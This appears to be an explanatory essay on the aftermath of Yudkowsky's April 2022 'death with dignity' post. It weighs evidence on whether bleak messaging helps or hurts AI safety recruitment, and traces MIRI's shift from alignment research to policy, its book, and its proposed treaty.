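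Training programs also have a limited number of places. If the post inspired an excellent applicant who took a place that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, the field gained only the difference between them. Similarly, when someone gave up, another person may have filled their place. Both the gains and the losses are therefore smaller than the personal stories suggest, except for unusually talented people and those, like P., who worked on their own.

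By McAleese's estimates, technical research doubled between 2022 and 2025, while other AI safety work grew fivefold. Some of the fivefold increase may come from counting more organizations. But if the April 2022 post had been the main cause of growth, more of it would likely have been in technical alignment, which Yudkowsky considered the heart of the problem. The much faster rise in policy and related work fits better with new attention from the public and governments after ChatGPT's release.

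### What researchers know about bleak messages

Surveys of people in the field can't settle whether pessimism makes them quit. The five MIRI employees in Bensinger's 2021 survey were still working on the problem despite their gloomy estimates, so some people can keep working with a grim forecast, at least for a while. But the survey left out anyone who had already despaired and left the field. A survey of morale among current researchers would also miss these people. Even if it linked pessimism to low morale, the low morale might have come first, since unhappy people may find a hopeless forecast easier to believe.

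Experiments avoid these problems by deciding at random who gets the bleak message. In the largest relevant one, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to a control group or to one of eleven short exercises and messages that experts had proposed. One of these presented frightening facts about the consequences of warming to arouse negative emotions, in the style often called "doom and gloom".

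Vlasceanu and colleagues then asked participants how strongly they believed in climate change, whether they supported policies against it, and whether they would share climate information on social media. As a fourth measure, participants could work through up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page finished.

The frightening message increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention. None of the eleven interventions increased the amount of work people did to plant trees, and several reduced it. Even the most effective interventions strengthened beliefs by only 2.3 percent and policy support by only 2.6 percent.

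The difference between sharing and planting matters for the April 2022 post. Writing a comment about reorienting your life takes an amount of effort closer to sharing a link than to checking several pages of numbers, and alignment research takes far more than either. If the climate result carries over, a bleak post would produce plenty of discussion and dramatic announcements but little additional work. The 540 comments fit the first half of that prediction.

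Older research gives more support to the use of frightening messages. In *Appealing to fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 127 papers, mostly about health, with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, frightening messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 61st percentile. They found no conditions under which fear made people do the opposite of what the message recommended.

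Fear worked better when the message also told people that they could do what it recommended and that doing so would help. A warning about lung cancer usually comes with advice to stop smoking, which really does reduce the risk. Yudkowsky offered dignity instead of a remedy, and the post's effect on many readers probably depended on whether they accepted that substitute. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found larger effects when the message asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than when it asked for sustained effort, which alignment research requires.

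Bleakness can also make people doubt the message. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more skeptical of global warming after reading the terrible ending. Something similar might explain why joraine started hoping that the whole field was ridiculous, though the sample was small and joraine had given a reason for that hope unrelated to fairness.

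These experiments all tested ordinary people who spent a few minutes with a message from strangers. Yudkowsky was writing for an unusual audience, many of whom had read him for years and had already thought about the end of the world. He wanted a few of them to do difficult, highly skilled work for a long time. We can learn little about such people from an average effect, because one exceptional recruit might matter more than a thousand readers who did nothing. The experiments still give us reason to distrust enthusiasm that takes no effort to express, and to expect a frightening message to work better when it offers something useful to do.

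### An experiment that could settle it

A good experiment would recruit people who have applied to an introductory AI safety course but haven't yet chosen a career. The organizers would give everyone the same technical material, then randomly assign each person one of four short readings. The first would give a nearly hopeless forecast and recommend dying with dignity. The second would give the same forecast but recommend playing to your outs. The third would put the chance of success at about 30 percent, as Vanessa Kosoy did, and the fourth would give no forecast.

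If the organizers kept the rest of the text the same, comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the framing, and comparing the second with the third would show the effect of the odds. The organizers wouldn't have to lie to participants, since serious people hold each of these views and could be named in the readings. They would also have to warn participants that the material might upset them, offer help to anyone who struggled, and stop early if one reading was doing serious harm.

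They would then follow everyone for at least two years, including those who dropped the subject. They would record how many hours each person spent on AI safety, which jobs they applied for, and how they were coping. Experts would judge the quality of each person's work without knowing which reading that person had received. Quality matters because the field could gain the effort of ten discouraged amateurs and still be worse off if it lost one very good researcher.

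Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of the people who saw no forecast were working in the field two years later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 15 percent, the organizers would need about 690 people in each group, or roughly 2,750 in total, two and a half times as many as McAleese counted in the field in 2025. Detecting a difference in the number of exceptional researchers would take far more people.

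Even then, the participants would have grown up with ChatGPT and years of headlines about extinction, so they might react differently from someone who opened LessWrong on 1 April 2022. The best remaining evidence about those 2022 readers is probably in old application forms. Many programs ask applicants why they want to work on AI safety, and a researcher could compare answers from before the post, from the eight months between the post and ChatGPT's release, and from after the release. The researcher could also ask joraine, P. and birdy what they ended up doing.

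## Whether MIRI itself gave up

Many people who read the April 2022 post, or only its title, concluded that MIRI had given up. Rob Bensinger denied this within weeks, but LessWrong users were still arguing about it in 2023.

### Why people believed it

People had reasons besides the headline to think MIRI had given up. In 2017, MIRI had begun a research program that it kept mostly private. Developers normally build AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge collection of numbers little by little until the system performs well, but nobody can then say what most of the numbers do. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for AI that would make alignment feasible. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried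 it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory, but he thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

MIRI didn't name a replacement for the project. Some staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others experimented with new ideas. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of other alignment researchers' proposals, and said their next direction probably wouldn't resemble anything popular outside MIRI.

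Outsiders had trouble judging what MIRI had accomplished, because its researchers kept their work private unless they had a reason to publish it. It did publish some mathematics in 2020. Scott Garrabrant developed a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy worked on how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

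In the 2023 argument, one commenter cited MIRI's "general lack of visible activity over the last few years". When somebody listed MIRI's recent writings, the commenter agreed that many were valuable but said the remark referred to roughly 2017 to 2021, "which does look sparse". The commenter thought people had good reason to suspect that MIRI was giving up long before the April 2022 post. A former employee remembered MIRI withdrawing from collaboration in those years to concentrate on research, and thought Yudkowsky had lost about a year of intellectual output to a health experiment. But the same person had helped MIRI look for new researchers until around the start of the pandemic, which suggests that MIRI was not giving up during that time.

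By April 2022, a reader who had followed MIRI closely knew that its main project had failed and that it hadn't announced another. Evan Gaensbauer said that some people felt "hung out to dry", and he thought the confusion had spread to at least a few people in every part of the field. Bensinger acknowledged that MIRI was overdue for a post setting out its strategy in one place, which it published nearly two years later.

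### The case that it hadn't

A MIRI employee considered the claim that MIRI had given up obviously false, because believing it required about four mistakes at once. A reader would have to miss that Yudkowsky defined dignity as working to reduce the risk, and either take a joke title literally or forget that MIRI employs other people. They would also have to assume that the staff were publishing long arguments about AI for fun, and that anyone with a high p(doom) must stop trying.

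The employee compared MIRI to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The employee argued that if GiveDirectly paused most of its payments because they weren't reaching the poor cheaply enough, and spent the time looking for a better method, nobody should say it had given up on poverty.

This is a good argument that the surrender reading was wrong, but a weaker one that it was obviously wrong. Someone who saw only the headline and remembered the 2020 statement could make most of these mistakes without being careless. Raemon regretted having used the word "obviously".

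MIRI's staff could also point to work in progress. Three people were working full-time on a surviving branch of the 2017 research. MIRI was funding Garrabrant's research, including workshops with another institute. Its Visible Thoughts Project paid people to write interactive stories along with the reasoning behind each step, as training data for an AI whose thinking people could follow. The project had produced two complete stories of 1,000 steps, and the employee who listed it admitted it was "not a stunning exemplar of efficient success".

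Raemon suggested more narrowly that MIRI had at least temporarily given up on doing technical research itself. The employees rejected this too, because some of the research had never stopped. Duncan Sabien thought there was some truth in Raemon's suggestion when applied to the leaders. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares would both have said in 2020 that they spent time every working day on a technical research program, but neither would have said so in 2023.

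Another respondent conceded that critics could make a case for "MIRI doesn't know what to do" or "MIRI is adrift", but was puzzled that people had instead chosen an insult that was false. MIRI's leaders could see plenty of small things worth trying, but no strategy with more than a microscopic chance of saving the world. A commenter joked that people in that position are socially expected to do busywork so that nobody thinks they're lazy.

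"Adrift" seems about right for MIRI in 2021 and 2022. "Surrender" would be fair only from someone who had supported MIRI so that Yudkowsky and Soares would personally solve alignment, which they had stopped trying to do. MIRI wasn't short of money. Roko, a LessWrong user who later asked what MIRI was doing, counted 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022 and about $20 million in assets, enough for more than two and a half years at the 2020 spending rate of slightly over $7.4 million a year. Another commenter took this as evidence that the leaders could have funded more technical research but didn't think it was worth it.

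Later in 2022, Bensinger described Yudkowsky and Soares as discouraged. He said MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly to matter before AGI arrived. He still thought trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing, and hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches. He said MIRI would consider it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had a shred of hope. But it seldom found such people, and having money to offer didn't produce more of them.

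### From research to policy

MIRI's leaders spent much of 2022 publishing arguments they had previously kept private. The best known was "AGI Ruin", published in June. They also released a 2017 draft by Yudkowsky about what a responsible AGI project would need, such as good security and trustworthy people in charge. Staff had wanted to release it for years but never produced a revision they liked, so they published the original with reminders of its age. Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky and Soares now had fewer good alternatives to this kind of writing, since they weren't focusing on alignment research.

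In early 2023, Yudkowsky began addressing the general public. He wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and then gave a TED talk. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to concerned questions at a White House press briefing. In October, MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, would replace Soares as chief executive. Soares became president.

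Bourgon then took part in a US Senate forum on AI, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI's leaders wouldn't have predicted this at the start of the year. In their 2024 strategy update, they explained that they had changed their minds because they had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had reacted to their warnings better than they expected.

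This wasn't MIRI's first change of direction:

| Period | Main activity |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Trying to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | Working on alignment, after Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence needn't bring greater morality |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities interested in extinction risk and clear thinking |
| 2013 to 2016 | Mathematical research on how agents reason, and helping an alignment field get started |
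| 2017 to 2020 | The mostly private research program |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan and publishing arguments |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

In MIRI's first newsletter since July 2022, Stewart (2024) reported that MIRI was expanding its communications staff and starting a team to study the technical side of AI regulation. The new team had two members, and MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of the year. The long gap between newsletters had probably added to doubts about whether MIRI still existed. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

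One MIRI staff member recorded a dissent in the strategy update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. This person doubted that regulation would achieve much in the next one to three years, and wanted technical evidence aimed at government advisers and decision-makers in AI companies rather than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One commenter on the EA Forum had hoped for the change for a while, but another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

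Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong user, asked in the comments on MIRI's update why it based its whole argument for slowing down AI on the claim that alignment is hard. Dai warned that if researchers appeared to make progress on alignment, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other reasons for slowing down. This could happen even if the progress weren't real, since most people couldn't tell the difference.

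### How this fits with the April 2022 post

By 2024, MIRI had made getting people to listen its top priority, although Yudkowsky had thought in April 2022 that this wouldn't be enough, because a less careful lab would carry on.

The two positions can be reconciled, since an enforced international halt would also stop the careless lab. MIRI did have to revise its opinion of governments. In its strategy update, MIRI wrote that until recently it had put much more hope in a technical solution because the difficulties of a treaty were so obvious.

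This reversed the order of MIRI's plan. MIRI used to think the most likely route to safety was for a responsible project to build a limited, aligned AGI first and use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Researchers would have to solve a hard part of alignment quickly, but could take their time over the rest. Under the new plan, governments would stop the race without help from AGI, so nobody would have to rush to solve alignment.

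MIRI didn't become more optimistic about alignment itself. In his statement for the Senate forum, Bourgon said humanity was "nowhere near solving" it, though he hoped that a large effort, possibly lasting generations, would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares went further in the strategy update. They thought people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. Yudkowsky had doubted in April 2022 that there was time for this, but a halt would provide it.

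MIRI described its policy work as very unlikely to save anyone, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, written by an outside researcher who at first found this baffling, describes it as "playing to the outs, or dying with dignity". That seems fair, because by Yudkowsky's definition, someone who thinks the odds are terrible and picks whatever improves them most is pursuing dignity. In this sense MIRI did adopt the joke strategy, although it had stopped using the name.

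MIRI also thought the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier. Bensinger had said in April 2022 that the organization would revise its pessimism if things got better, and it made this small revision less than two years later.

### The book and the treaty

The change was still hard to see from outside. When Roko asked what MIRI had done over the previous 12 months, a member of its communications team replied that 2024 had looked quiet largely because the staff were busy making the change. They were putting most of their effort into large projects that they would announce later, and were doing much less alignment research than before.

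Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, Albergotti (2025) asked Yudkowsky about the book's tone for the article *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Yudkowsky answered that some readers might be put off, but that somebody at some point has to say what is happening "and then see how the world responds". In April 2022, his reason for speaking plainly had been that everyone was going to die anyway, but he now sounded at least curious about the response.

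The book's title begins with "if". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, gives as its last key point that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had called survival "unattainable". People still remembered the older message, however. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book for the website Lawfare, began with the "death with dignity" announcement.

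In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty under which countries would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without a risk of catastrophe. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would mainly limit the scale of AI training through thresholds on computation and restrict certain kinds of research. The team had already compared four ways governments might handle AI, and it thought only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk.

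The proposed international agreement addresses the complaint that the April 2022 post contained no plan. Readers can argue about its terms, even if they disagree about whether countries would sign it or could enforce it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version for general readers, still begins by calling catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

MIRI (2025) also announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million and a grant to match the first $1.6 million. It had skipped its usual winter appeal in 2020, saying it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

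In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the long-term risks. MIRI had also published an article in *The Hill*, a newspaper read in Congress, asking the US government to lead the way to a global halt. Six of the governance team's papers were going to a workshop at a major machine learning conference. By then the book was available in seven other languages.

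Some of the results MIRI reported are hard to evaluate. At the end of a panel debate that included Soares, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson supported a treaty to ban superintelligence, and a clip of Soares speaking at Harvard spread widely on TikTok. These show that MIRI was reaching people, but getting attention is much easier than getting a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders told a forum in April 2026 that Congress had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

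On 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary with a LessWrong post that shared its title. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked for "all hands on deck". By early December, after AI company employees and executives had called for a slowdown, MIRI was telling readers that the global conversation on AI had begun.

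MIRI's work after the announcement shows that it had not given up, though its leaders expected that it would probably fail. The people who called the announcement a surrender in 2022 were wrong to predict that MIRI would stop trying.

### Whether MIRI learned from its failure

In 2025, Benquo, a LessWrong user who had written several essays on how institutions go wrong, argued that the April 2022 post should have led to a lot of open-minded discussion of what had gone wrong in MIRI's thinking, "not just a pivot". The alignment movement that Yudkowsky did much to popularize had helped produce OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considers a catastrophe. By Benquo's account, it had also paid for a profession of AI safety workers whom Yudkowsky mostly considers dishonest. Yudkowsky and his supporters had intended neither result.

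One commenter replied that MIRI had been much more willing to play along with AI companies and effective altruists before 2022, and had criticized them openly since then. Benquo answered that this wasn't enough unless MIRI had also investigated why being agreeable had once seemed like a good strategy. The commenter assumed that it had, and thought people should judge MIRI by whether it was now opposing its adversaries successfully, not by whether it had shown the public its reasoning.

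MIRI had other defenders. One thought it had set itself a great scientific challenge with a deadline it didn't control, so its failure called for less self-examination than one whose causes were all internal. Oliver Habryka said he had spent many hundreds of hours, perhaps more than a thousand, examining the community's mistakes or calling for others to do so. Benquo replied that complaining about problems is different from explaining them. A third commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had written the April 2022 post to make people stop and rethink everything. Someone answered that this would be a strange purpose for MIRI's founder and chief decision-maker, who had long favored secrecy. But one reader said the post had that effect on them. They lost faith that MIRI had a plan and decided they had to take responsibility for the problem themselves.

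MIRI did explain some of its changes. Soares listed three possible causes of the research failure in 2020, without choosing between them, and the 2024 update gave reasons for turning to policy. According to that update, MIRI's leaders were surprised by how sensibly ordinary people reacted to hearing about the danger, which means they had underestimated the public for years while they concentrated on technical audiences. That mistake would be a good subject for the inquiry Benquo wanted. Perhaps nobody would have listened before ChatGPT and MIRI lost little by waiting, but if people would have listened in 2016, it lost years in which it could have been making its case.

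Donors have asked for a fuller record too. In the comments on the 2025 fundraiser, one critic asked what MIRI's unpublished projects had been, what they had cost and whether any were still running. For projects too dangerous to describe, the critic would have accepted the number of hours worked and any later effect. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated how much the organization had withheld out of fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear wasn't why it didn't publish complete lists of its work and spending. If so, MIRI could tell donors much more about those years than it has.
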